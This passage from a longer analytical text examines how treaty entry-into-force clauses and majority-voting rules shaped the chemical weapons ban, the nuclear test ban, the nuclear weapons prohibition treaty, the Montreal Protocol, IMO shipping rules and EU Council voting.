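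These votes somewhat damaged the standing of Syria and Russia but compelled neither to do anything. The conference can only recommend sanctions, and for anything stronger it has to bring the case to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Syria ignored the organisation until rebels overthrew its government in December 2024.

### What the chemical ban achieved

Eight countries declared a total of more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. The United States destroyed the last of these weapons at an army depot in Kentucky in July 2023, and inspectors confirmed it. No treaty other than the Chemical Weapons Convention has eliminated a whole declared class of weapons of mass destruction under international inspection.

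The two largest owners, Russia and the United States, were very late. The original deadline of 2007 was extended to 2012, but Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. In 2011 member states voted 101 to 1, with Iran against, to let the two countries continue under closer reporting instead of penalising them. That was sensible, because the delays were mostly technical and legal and both countries were plainly destroying the weapons. The vote also shows how gently the organisation treats a powerful member that misses a legal deadline.

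Joining the Chemical Weapons Convention did not stop states from cheating. Syria joined in 2013 because the United States was threatening air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, kept some back, and used sarin again in April 2017. In September 2017, the OPCW certified that Russia had destroyed all the chemical weapons it had declared. The Salisbury poisoning, less than six months later, involved a type of agent that Russia had never declared. Ukraine and the United States have since accused Russian troops of using chemical agents on the battlefield, which Russia denies.

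Any member of the convention can demand a "challenge inspection" of another at short notice to look for hidden weapons. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote within twelve hours to stop it. This shifts the usual burden from the accuser to the suspect, which needs 31 votes to keep inspectors out. Yet no government asked for such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, probably because a search that found nothing would have helped to clear the suspect. The American law that implements the convention also lets the President refuse an inspection on grounds of national security.

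### India and the test ban

India ratified the chemical weapons treaty on 3 September 1996 and voted against the test ban a week later. The chemical treaty applied the same rules to every member, and it required India to declare and destroy a stockpile whose existence it had denied. India thought the test ban would let five countries that had finished testing keep their bombs.

Negotiations on the test ban began in the Conference on Disarmament in January 1994. The Conference had to take every decision by consensus, including the procedural ones it must repeat each year, because the United States and the Soviet Union had insisted on this in 1978 (Johnson 2009, *Unfinished Business*). Johnson, who followed the talks in Geneva, calls the rule a recipe for paralysis, because negotiations are needed precisely where some states want to keep a weapon. The members could sometimes work around it.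 At the start of 1995 they failed to agree on an agenda, so the president of the Conference got them to agree to keep negotiating as if they had one.

The five recognised nuclear powers all wanted to keep some right to test, but they could not agree on what to exempt. France resumed testing in the Pacific in 1995, prompting boycotts and demonstrations in many countries. Johnson credits this outrage, along with technical advice from government and independent scientists, with pushing the United States and France to accept a ban on nuclear explosions of any size. This was more than the states without nuclear weapons had expected.

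India demanded more. In the first week of the 1996 session, it submitted three papers that tied the treaty and its entry into force to a timetable for abolishing nuclear weapons, as the Acronym Institute reported at the time. The nuclear powers refused. India still said that it would not veto the treaty and would let others adopt it, according to the ASPI Strategist's *Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties*. It changed its mind because of the clause on entry into force.

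### Forty-four names

Article XIV of the treaty requires 44 listed states to ratify before it can enter into force. They are the countries that took part in the Conference's 1996 session and had nuclear power or research reactors. Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains that the treaty takes effect 180 days after the last of them ratifies.

The United States would have accepted a shorter list of the five nuclear powers plus a certain number of other states. The ASPI Strategist says China insisted on including India, Israel and Pakistan, the three "threshold" states that could make a bomb but had not joined the NPT. Russia would not join without China, and Britain also insisted on naming the three. The Indian magazine Frontline (1999) described the clause as a device to capture the threshold states, worked out in backroom manoeuvres.

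China reasonably feared that if it gave up testing while India remained free to test, India could close part of the gap between them. A list of states that must all ratify before the treaty takes effect protects against this if it includes the rival, because no state on the list has to give up anything until they all do.

India regarded the same clause as coercion. An earlier draft had based its list of required states on who would host monitoring stations, and India withdrew its stations from the plan to stay off the list. The chairman, Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, then switched to the list based on reactors, which also included India. India's complaint was legally weak, because the clause put no obligation on India and only made other states wait for it. The political objection was easier to understand, since India would have taken the blame every year for holding up a treaty that most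 of the world wanted.

In August 1996 India refused to let the Conference adopt the text. The Nuclear Weapon Archive notes that the 61-nation Conference required unanimous support, so this one refusal ended the negotiation.

### Taking the text to New York

India could not veto the text in the General Assembly, which votes by majority. Australia and 127 co-sponsors submitted it, and the Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, according to SIPRI's *'Unfinished business' on the anniversary of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. India, Bhutan and Libya voted against. Seventy-one states, including all five nuclear powers, signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature.

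A government that blocks a text in one forum therefore cannot always stop its adoption in another. But Australia's resolution put forward the Geneva text unchanged, including Article XIV, because reopening any article might have lost the nuclear powers' support. India could no longer block the text's adoption, but Article XIV still allowed it to stop the treaty from taking effect.

Governments repeated the manoeuvre in 2013 with the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus at the negotiating conference in March. The Assembly adopted the treaty five days later by 154 votes to 3, and it was in force by the end of 2014 because it needed ratification by only 50 states, and any 50 would do. Russia has never joined it, and the United States signed but did not ratify. In both cases the Assembly got round the objectors, but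 whether the treaty then entered into force depended on its entry clause.

### The nine missing states

Of the 44, India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but not ratified, according to the CTBTO (2025), the organisation in Vienna that is preparing for the treaty. In July 2026, Tonga became the 179th state to ratify (Matangi Tonga's *Tonga ratifies Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, completing Treaty across Pacific region* (2026)), but this did not bring the treaty closer to taking effect because Tonga is not one of the 44.

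India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and Pakistan followed within weeks. The United States could then have put pressure on both by ratifying the treaty, but Helms held it in committee for two years. When Democrats demanded action in the autumn of 1999, the Republican leaders, who knew they had enough votes to defeat it, scheduled a quick vote. Sixty-two senators signed a letter asking to postpone the vote, but it went ahead on 13 October. The treaty got 48 votes in favour and 51 against, far short of the two thirds it needed. Opponents doubted that monitors could detect very small explosions and that American warheads would stay reliable without tests.

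Clinton had won the Senate vote on the chemical weapons treaty two and a half years earlier, against the same committee chairman and a Republican majority of about the same size. The test ban had no deadline and could not take effect without the United States, so senators who voted no did not have to fear that it would go ahead and shut American companies out. The entry clause thus removed one of the arguments that had worked in 1997. The comparison is imperfect because the test ban also had no industry behind it, it restricted weapons that the country meant to keep, and relations between Clinton and the Senate had grown worse after his impeachment.

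China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 but has not ratified it, and by most accounts is waiting for the United States to ratify first. Egypt ties its position to Israel's nuclear status. Because the treaty cannot enter into force until all 44 listed states ratify it, each has a defensible reason to wait for another.

Russia ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 2000, but eight of the states whose ratification was required had still not ratified by 2018 (nonproliferation.eu, 2018). In November 2023 Vladimir Putin signed a law revoking Russia's ratification, saying that Russia should have the same status as the United States. Russia remains a signatory and said that it would not test unless the United States did. Because the treaty was still not in force without the remaining required states, Russia could make this political gesture without giving up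 anything the treaty had yet provided.

### Testing policy since 2025

At the end of October 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary then said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Putin told his officials to prepare proposals on possible Russian tests. Trump accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

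The United States made the most specific accusation early in 2026, alleging that China had carried out a very small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, says in the association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that the available monitoring data are inconclusive. He told diplomats in October that an American test would probably set off a chain of others. No country has openly carried out a nuclear explosion since North Korea in 2017.

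In the meantime the signatories have built most of the treaty's monitoring system. The preparatory commission they set up in November 1996 runs about 300 of the 337 planned stations and laboratories. The system detects shock waves in the ground, the oceans and the air, and samples the air for radioactive particles and gases. North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, was rather weak and the network was only 60 per cent complete, but 20 stations around the world detected it, according to a comment by the commission's head in Johnson's history.

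The commission cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site until the treaty is in force. After that, 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council could order an inspection, and no state could veto it. Kimball points out that such an inspection is needed in the Lop Nur dispute, since seismic records alone may not distinguish a very small nuclear explosion from a chemical one or an earthquake. The commission also depends on contributions from states that the treaty does not yet bind, and in August 2026 The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reported that money problems threatened the monitoring.

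Governments have behaved much as though the ban were law. Kimball counts more than 2,000 nuclear explosions before the treaty, and there have been fewer than a dozen since, according to Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*. The treaty is not the only reason, since the Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992, all before the talks began. France and China stopped in 1996 after finishing their last series. But the moratorium has lasted through several bad periods in great-power relations, probably in part because the treaty made any test easy to detect and embarrassing to explain. Signatories also have the usual interim duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, but they can renounce that duty. Many states told the 2025 conference on the treaty that moratoria cannot replace a binding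 ban.

### A ban without the nuclear powers

These decades of waiting led supporters of nuclear disarmament to seek a treaty that did not need every state's agreement. In December 2016 the UN General Assembly called a conference to negotiate a complete ban on nuclear weapons, under rules that allowed decisions by vote. The nuclear-armed states stayed away, and so did nearly all the allies they protect. On 7 July 2017 the conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) by 122 votes to 1. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, voted against, and Singapore abstained.

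The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons needed ratification by any 50 states. It reached that number in October 2020 and entered into force three months later. Before then, the United States had written to governments that had ratified it, urging them to withdraw. The treaty now has 75 parties and 26 further signatories, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026), a report from the UN's news service. These are a majority of the world's countries, but none of them has nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France declared on the day the treaty was adopted that they did not intend to "sign, ratify or ever become party to it".

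Its first review conference ended in New York on 4 December 2026. The parties adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus. They agreed to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off a trust fund to pay for it (Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026)). The declaration rejected nuclear deterrence as a "fallacy" and invited all other states to join, according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). Six months earlier, in the same city, the NPT's members had failed to agree on anything, but they include nuclear-armed states, whose presence makes consensus much harder to reach.

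The treaty's supporters expect it to work through stigma rather than by binding the nuclear powers directly. They argue that once most countries treat a weapon as illegitimate, banks and pension funds become reluctant to finance its makers, voters in allied countries begin to ask why their governments rely on it, and its owners eventually find it a liability. Campaigners point to the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, whose rules the United States largely followed for years though it never joined. They also ask why Washington lobbied against a treaty it considered useless.

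The history of the test ban gives this argument some support, since public anger in 1995 moved two nuclear powers further than they had meant to go. But the protesters were asking France to stop doing something visible, and stopping had little effect on its arsenal. Giving up the arsenal is a much larger demand, and public pressure has far more effect in Paris or Washington than in Pyongyang. The landmine example has weakened too, because Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving that treaty out of fear of Russia. The president of the General Assembly told the review conference that the world's nuclear stockpile was expected to grow. Nine years is a short time to change how governments see a weapon, but so far no nuclear-armed state, and no ally under its formal protection, has moved towards joining.

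### Choosing whose ratification counts

If a treaty can enter into force only after certain essential states ratify it, any one of them can block it, but a treaty that lacks this condition may take effect without the states it was meant to bind.

The shorter list of required states that the Americans preferred would not have brought the test ban into force, because China and the United States themselves have not ratified it. Requiring ratification by any 65 states, as the chemical treaty did, would have brought it into force by about 2001, but the same states might not have ratified under that rule. Russia could ratify in 2000 knowing that the list kept the treaty from taking effect, so it was not yet bound by anything new. Under the 65-state rule, its parliament would have had to accept a ban that did not bind China or the United States, and it might well have refused.

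Requiring a set number of ratifications, from any states, suited the chemical weapons treaty because early members lost little by joining first. Most had no chemical weapons, the United States was already destroying its own, and states that stayed out lost trade. The nuclear ban used the same kind of rule but gave states outside it no comparable reason to join. A later section covers the theory of how such minimums affect states' decisions to join.

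If only three states can build a technology, a treaty that leaves one out may be pointless anyway, so requiring all three to ratify gives them little power they did not already have. The mistake in the test ban treaty was to require ratification by dozens more states. Few people would have thought a test ban worthless without Egypt, which has no nuclear weapons and has promised under the NPT not to acquire any, yet Egypt can keep the treaty from entering into force just as China can.

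The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America, was to take effect only when every state in the region had joined and the nuclear powers had given certain guarantees. However, each government could waive these conditions for itself when it ratified. Mexico and most of the others did so and were bound at once. Brazil and Chile ratified without the waiver so that they would not be bound before their neighbours, and Argentina did not ratify at the time. The option to waive let the treaty take effect among willing states while allowing more cautious ones to join without going first. The treaty did not bind Argentina, Brazil and Chile until 1994, after elected governments had replaced military ones and Argentina and Brazil had begun to inspect each other's nuclear plants.

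## Ozone and shipping rules changed by majority vote

The nuclear test ban has stalled because it binds nobody until every listed state ratifies it. But under two environmental treaties, states ratify once, and a majority can then change the rules without asking each government again. These are the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, and the convention on pollution from ships, which governments run through the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency.

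### Adjustments and amendments

In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. It entered into force in January 1989, once at least 11 states accounting for two thirds of world consumption had ratified it. Most of the big users therefore had to ratify first, though the treaty did not name them.

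Governments settled these terms before anyone had firmly linked CFCs to actual damage, so they needed a quick way to tighten the limits later. Article 2(9) lets the parties change the limits and deadlines for chemicals already on the treaty's lists through a procedure called an adjustment. The treaty secretariat circulates a proposal six months before the parties meet, and they must first try to agree by consensus. If that fails, two thirds of those voting can adopt the change, provided they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the developed ones. The adjustment is then "binding on all Parties", as quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, so a party that voted no cannot opt out. It normally takes effect six months after formal notice.

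The first version of the rule favoured large consumers, because the two-thirds majority had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption. A 1990 amendment, published by the Ozone Secretariat, replaced that test with the two majorities. Since then, either group of countries, developed or developing, has been able to block an adjustment, but no single state can.

Adding a chemical requires an amendment. Two thirds of the parties can adopt one, but it binds only those that ratify it. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) finds that many of the most dramatic changes came through adjustments instead. The parties moved from halving CFC use in developed countries to ending it by 2000, and then brought the date forward to 1996. In 2007 they agreed to phase out HCFCs, the first generation of substitutes, about ten years earlier than planned. This bound China,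 the largest producer.

The parties have adopted adjustments at seven meetings, always by consensus and never by vote, so no state has yet had to obey an ozone limit that it voted against. The voting rule may still have mattered, because a reluctant government that knows it can be outvoted has a reason to bargain for better terms instead of refusing. But the parties might have agreed anyway, and we cannot tell from the record which explanation is right.

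### How the ozone treaty gained every country

All 198 possible parties (197 states and the European Union) have joined the Montreal Protocol. The treaty penalized staying out with trade bans. From 1990, members had to ban imports of the listed chemicals from non-parties, and later they also banned exports to them and imports of products, such as refrigerators, that contained the chemicals. A non-party could avoid the bans by showing that it met the treaty's limits. South Korea, which had planned to expand its CFC industry, joined in 1992 largely to protect its exports.

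Trade bans were a weaker threat to countries with a huge home market and few exports of such goods. China and India refused to join without funding. The treaty already gave developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a ten-year delay, and in 1990 the developed countries agreed to a Multilateral Fund to pay the extra cost of switching. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developed and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the fund's executive committee, so donors cannot control it alone.

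Producers also came to want the treaty. The United States had restricted CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and further national limits looked likely. According to DeSombre, the American industry's trade association and DuPont, a major manufacturer, backed international controls during the negotiations because they did not want foreign competitors to avoid the costs they faced at home. Companies developing substitutes would also gain a world market. She considers this partly luck, because CFCs were a small family of man-made chemicals with limited uses, and some of the firms that made them were also best placed to replace them.

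By November 2026 the parties had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Some cheating has occurred. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted. Despite this episode, the treaty meets all three tests of success set out at the start: the main producers are members, the limits bind them, and production collapsed. Some of the fall would have happened without the treaty, because the United States and several European countries were already restricting CFCs, but those countries could not have made China or India follow.

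### The Kigali Amendment

Amendment is much slower, as the limits on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) show. HFCs replaced CFCs in cooling equipment and do not harm ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. They were not on the treaty's lists, so the parties had to negotiate an amendment, which took seven years. The parties adopted it in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016, and it entered into force in 2019 after 20 of them ratified it.

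allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%* (2026) counts 176 of 198 possible parties to the amendment ten years after its adoption, including China, India and the United States. The 22 still outside include Algeria, Iran, Iraq, Kazakhstan, Qatar and Ukraine. An adjustment would have bound all of them within months. The bans on trading HFCs with non-parties do not begin until 2033, so countries that stay out lose little for now.

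According to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), developed countries must cut HFCs by 85 per cent by 2036. Most developing countries have until 2045 to make an 80 per cent cut, and a group that includes India and several Gulf states has until 2047 to make an 85 per cent cut. The hot countries whose demand for air conditioning is growing fastest agreed because they were given later dates. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the next year.

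Funding is getting tighter, however. An expert panel estimated that the fund would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026). In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, nearly half of it left over from earlier years. The Ozone Secretariat calls this adequate. At the same meeting the parties could not agree on arrangements for new atmospheric monitoring stations, so they adopted no decision. They still seek consensus on questions they could legally put to a vote.

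### Silence as consent at the IMO

Shipping governments changed their procedure because the old one had failed. Early maritime conventions required two thirds of the parties to accept each amendment expressly. As more states joined, more acceptances were needed, and most governments had no urgent reason to submit one. IMO's *Conventions* records that none of the amendments made between 1966 and 1973 to the 1960 convention on safety at sea received enough acceptances to enter into force. A 1971 amendment on the size of oil tanks also received too few and is still not in force, according to i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*.

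The conventions of the early 1970s therefore introduced tacit acceptance for their technical rules. The procedure for MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships, is in its Article 16, which South Africa's *Marine Pollution (Prevention of Pollution from Ships) Act* (1986) reprints. It has four steps:

1. The IMO circulates a proposed change to all parties at least six months before its environment committee considers it.
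2. The committee adopts the change if two thirds of the parties present and voting agree. Only parties to the convention can vote.
3. The committee sets a date at least ten months away. On that date the change counts as accepted, unless one third of the parties have objected, or parties whose merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage.
4. Six months later the change enters into force for every party except those that have formally refused it or declared that they must first approve it expressly.

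The whole process now usually takes 18 to 24 months, and in most cases nobody objects. *Amendments To the Appendix to Annex V*, for example, records a change to the rules on ships' garbage that took effect in August 2005 without objection.

Unlike an ozone adjustment, tacit acceptance lets each state refuse a rule, but refusal is of limited use to a shipping nation. Under MARPOL, ports must not treat ships from non-parties more favourably than others, so a ship whose government has refused a rule must usually still obey it to trade with countries that accepted it. A state that wants to avoid a rule does better to block its adoption or gather enough objections afterwards to defeat it. The tonnage test helps such a state because Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, which register ships for foreign owners, together hold around two fifths of world tonnage. A few governments with large registers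 could therefore defeat a rule that a hundred others support.

### The Net-Zero Framework

The hardest test of this system is a plan to make ships pay for greenhouse gas emissions. Shipping produces about 3 per cent of the world total, and in 2023 IMO members agreed to aim for net zero by or around 2050. The Net-Zero Framework would limit large ships' emissions per unit of energy used and tighten the limit every year. Ships above the limit would buy "remedial units" at $100 or $380 per tonne, depending on how far they exceeded it. The money would go into a fund to reward cleaner fuels and help poorer countries.

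In April 2025 the committee approved the draft by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions. The opponents included Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters. Several Pacific island states abstained because they wanted a stronger measure, a flat levy on all emissions. The United States had walked out of the talks. Approval only sends a text forward for adoption, which requires two thirds of the votes cast for or against. The draft received well above that share, with 63 of 79.

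Before the adoption session in October, the United States threatened the framework's supporters with tariffs and port taxes, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework*. An official statement also raised the possibility of visa restrictions on crews and sanctions on officials who promoted the plan. Delegates complained of bullying. American negotiators also wanted the framework to take effect only after two thirds of the parties had expressly accepted it, a condition Article 16 lets the committee impose. That would have brought back the procedure that had failed in the 1960s.

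The vote on adoption never took place. On 17 October Singapore moved to postpone it, Saudi Arabia asked for a vote on the motion, and it passed by 57 to 49, according to Lamart, Nicholls and Campbell. Adjournment needed only a simple majority, not the two thirds required for adoption. China, which had backed the framework in April, voted for the delay. Some supporters had also begun to fear a narrow win, since states with half the world's tonnage could still overturn the framework by objecting. The adjournment also delayed a much less disputed measure, an emission control area in the North-East Atlantic, which DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year* lists on the same agenda.

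A year of further talks did not restore the majority. At a meeting that ended on 1 May 2026, 55 countries spoke for the framework and 51 for reopening or weakening it, according to Datamar News' *IMO Net Zero Framework survives assault but adoption remains uncertain*. A working group in November ended without an agreed text, although most of the states that spoke still backed the original design. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reports that several delegations had by then begun to argue that mandatory payments fall outside this part of the convention.

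The adoption session was due to resume on 4 December 2026, but the IMO used the day for the ordinary committee instead, and again nobody voted. Members agreed on a three-page outline for a new text. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the outline would replace the framework's two sets of targets with a single set that later splits in two, and it leaves the numbers open. It would also let companies meet their targets by investing in clean shipping projects, and possibly keep the returns, instead of paying into the fund. A group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq proposed this idea. Tonga warned that the outline only delays the major disputes until the next session.

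The United States had kept up the pressure. The head of the US Federal Maritime Commission threatened sanctions on ships and cargo from supporting states, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026). The committee will next meet on 8 April 2027, and the adjourned session could resume on 15 October 2027, two years late. Under the outline, the rules would enter into force in 2029, and ships would first have to comply in 2030.

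Arsenio Dominguez, the IMO's secretary-general, defended the decision not to vote. He argued that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate later work on guidelines, verification and certification (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). He has a point, because the IMO cannot enforce anything itself and relies on governments to inspect ships. But waiting for unity gives opponents something close to a veto, which the convention denies them.

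### What the outvoted stood to lose

The IMO has bound reluctant states by majority vote before. In July 2011 it adopted energy-efficiency standards for new ships by 49 votes to 5. China, Brazil and Saudi Arabia voted against the standards, which still took effect in 2013. However, these opponents had little at stake, because the rules covered only new ships and governments could postpone them for individual ships for up to four years.

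The IMO imposed its 2020 limit on sulphur in ship fuel even though it raised fuel bills by billions of dollars a year, so low cost cannot be the whole explanation. Shipowners everywhere paid much the same and could pass the expense on to customers, and no powerful government saw the limit as a threat to its economy. Carbon pricing, by contrast, is meant to reduce demand for the main export of Saudi Arabia and its allies, and the American government opposes it as a tax on its consumers. The total cost of a rule seems to matter less than whether that cost falls heavily on a state that can punish the others for voting for the rule.

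So majority rule held mainly where outvoted states had little to lose, and on ozone no state was outvoted. The United States, then the largest CFC producer, pushed for the treaty, and the fund paid many of the countries that might have resisted. Similar payments to the losers before the vote might extend majority rule to subjects where states have more to lose. But it is harder to imagine a fund large enough to compensate oil exporters for a lasting fall in demand, or a great power for giving up a weapon it thinks it needs.

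The framework's supporters could still act without the IMO by charging ships that enter their ports. The European Union has made ships pay for part of their emissions since 2024, and the main shipowners' association wants a single global rule partly to avoid paying more than once for the same emissions. Like the ozone treaty's trade bans, port charges affect countries that never agreed to them, since they apply to ships from those countries too. But every large economy eventually backed the ozone bans, whereas a coalition that taxed shipping emissions today would have to expect American retaliation.

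## The European Union: majority voting among sovereign states

The European Union (EU) has taken majority rule much further than the ozone and shipping treaties, which each cover a single subject. Its 27 member states have ratified treaties that let majorities pass most laws on trade, farming, the environment and product safety. National courts enforce those laws even in countries whose governments voted against them. The process began in 1951 with coal and steel, the industries that had armed both sides in two world wars.

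### An authority over coal and steel

In May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting French and German coal and steel under a joint authority that other European countries could join. He said this would make war between France and Germany "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". In April 1951 Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany signed a treaty to create the authority, and all six had ratified it by the summer of 1952.

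The *Treaty constituting the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951) created a High Authority of nine people, who decided by majority and could not take instructions from any government. Their decisions bound companies and member states without further ratification. The High Authority could tax coal and steel output, fine companies, break up cartels and forbid mergers. If a government broke the rules, the High Authority could withhold money due to that country or let the other member states retaliate, provided two thirds of the national ministers agreed. The government could appeal to a new Court of Justice.

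West Germany gave up less than it seemed to, because the Allied occupiers already limited its steel output and an international body controlled how much coal and steel the Ruhr exported. Joining the Community replaced controls on Germany alone with rules for all six members. France gained a secure supply of German coal and a say over an industry it feared. The six went ahead without Britain, then Western Europe's largest producer of coal and steel, which stayed out of the talks because France required participants to accept a binding authority in principle beforehand.

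The High Authority lost its first serious dispute with the governments. From 1958, cheap oil and imported coal left European mines with growing unsold stocks. The High Authority wanted to declare a "manifest crisis" and set production quotas, but it needed the ministers' assent. They refused in May 1959, with France and West Germany among the opponents. The High Authority had strong powers in everyday business but much weaker ones in an emergency, when governments most wanted to decide for themselves. In 1967 the *Treaty establishing a Single Council and a Single Commission* transferred its powers to the Commission, which now proposes EU laws and supervises how states apply them.

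The same six countries also tried to merge their armies. France proposed a European Defence Community in 1950, and the six signed the treaty in May 1952. Four of them had ratified it when the French National Assembly rejected it in August 1954 by 319 votes to 264. That one parliament's rejection ended the plan, even though France had proposed it and the United States had pressed hard for ratification.

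### Who owned Europe's plutonium

In 1957 the six founded Euratom, a community for civil nuclear energy. Article 86 of its treaty declares that special fissile materials, meaning plutonium and enriched uranium, "shall be the property of the Community". The next article gives whoever lawfully holds the material an "unlimited right of use and consumption", according to the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016). Holders must accept safeguards and health rules, and a supply agency has an option to buy what they produce, but they can otherwise treat the material as their own. Euratom is therefore less like the 1946 American plan for an international authority to own dangerous nuclear plants than Article 86 alone suggests.

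France and West Germany argued until early 1957 over who should own nuclear materials. France wanted Euratom to own them and control their supply, while West Germany preferred to leave them to private industry. According to CVCE's *Euratom's monopoly over the supply of fissile materials*, France offered exceptions for cases in which Euratom's supplies were too small or too expensive. In February 1957 the six leaders agreed that the Community would own only "special" materials, a category that excluded natural uranium.

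The treaty also exempted weapons from Euratom's safeguards, which do not cover material that a state is processing for defence or keeping at a military site. Euratom owns only material under safeguards, so France could test a bomb in 1960 without using any plutonium that belonged to Euratom.

In 1993 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the plutonium at Sellafield, Britain's main reprocessing site, belonged to the Community. The minister began the answer by quoting Article 86 (Hansard, 1993). When Britain left Euratom, Sellafield held more than 100 tonnes of plutonium. The withdrawal agreement ended the Community's title to it, and nobody had to move it. Ownership had not given Euratom physical control of the plants, and its inspectors have mattered far more.

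### The empty chair

The six also founded the European Economic Community in 1957, to create a common market. National ministers made its decisions in the Council. France, Italy and West Germany had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two, and Luxembourg one. Twelve of the 17 votes could pass a Commission proposal, so no single country could block one. But many important decisions needed unanimity until January 1966, when majority voting was due to spread to subjects such as farm prices and foreign trade.

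Charles de Gaulle, the French president, wanted to stop this. In 1965 the Commission proposed combining farm funding, which France wanted, with independent revenue for the Community and more budget powers for the European Parliament, which de Gaulle opposed. Talks broke down on 30 June, and French ministers boycotted the Council for about seven months, in what became known as the "empty chair" crisis. In September de Gaulle attacked majority voting as well.

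The other five governments refused to change the treaty. De Gaulle also lost support over the boycott among French farmers, who gained much from the Community, and in December he failed to win re-election in the first round. In January 1966 the six reached the Luxembourg compromise. They agreed that when a decision touched a state's "very important interests", ministers would try for a reasonable time to find a solution that everyone could accept. France added that the discussion must then continue until all agreed, and the six recorded that they differed on this point.

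The compromise had no legal force, and the treaty still allowed a majority to decide. Yet for almost twenty years ministers seldom outvoted a government that objected strongly, much as WTO members avoid the votes their rules allow. The custom began to weaken in May 1982, when Britain claimed a vital interest to delay a decision on farm prices during a dispute about its budget contribution. The others voted anyway, and Britain had to accept the result.

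Majority voting became routine because governments wanted a single market and vetoes were blocking it. In the mid-1980s, differing national standards kept many goods and services from crossing borders freely, and the Commission listed about 300 measures needed to complete the market. Any government could veto any of the important ones. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, disliked giving up vetoes, but she wanted the market and expected other countries to obstruct it. The Single European Act, in force from July 1987, let a qualified majority adopt most of the measures, though not those on tax or the free movement of people. All twelve members had to ratify the Act, and Ireland delayed it by six months because its Supreme Court ruled that the government needed to hold a referendum first.

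### A worked vote

Today a Commission proposal passes the Council if at least 55 per cent of the member states (15 of 27) vote for it and those states have at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. States with more than 35 per cent of the population can block a proposal only if there are at least four of them, so the three largest countries cannot block a law by themselves. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

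On 12 December 2025 the Council voted by 25 states to two to keep Russia's central bank assets frozen, according to LaPresse's *Ukraine, EU countries give green light to indefinite freeze on Russian assets* (2025). The two opponents, Hungary and Slovakia, have about 15 million of the EU's 450 million people, so the 25 supporters made up 93 per cent of the member states and had about 97 per cent of the population. The table compares this vote with three hypothetical ones.

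| States voting against | States in favour | Population in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary and Slovakia (the actual vote) | 25 | About 97% | Passes |
| France, Germany and Italy | 24 | About 53% | Passes, because only three states oppose it |
| France, Germany, Italy and Malta | 23 | About 53% | Fails on population |
| The 13 smallest states | 14 | About 90% | Fails on the number of states |

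Malta has little more than half a million people, but its vote can decide whether three countries with almost half of the EU's population get their way. In the last row, states with a tenth of the population stop all the others. The formula protects large and small countries only if they find allies.

### Why outvoted governments comply

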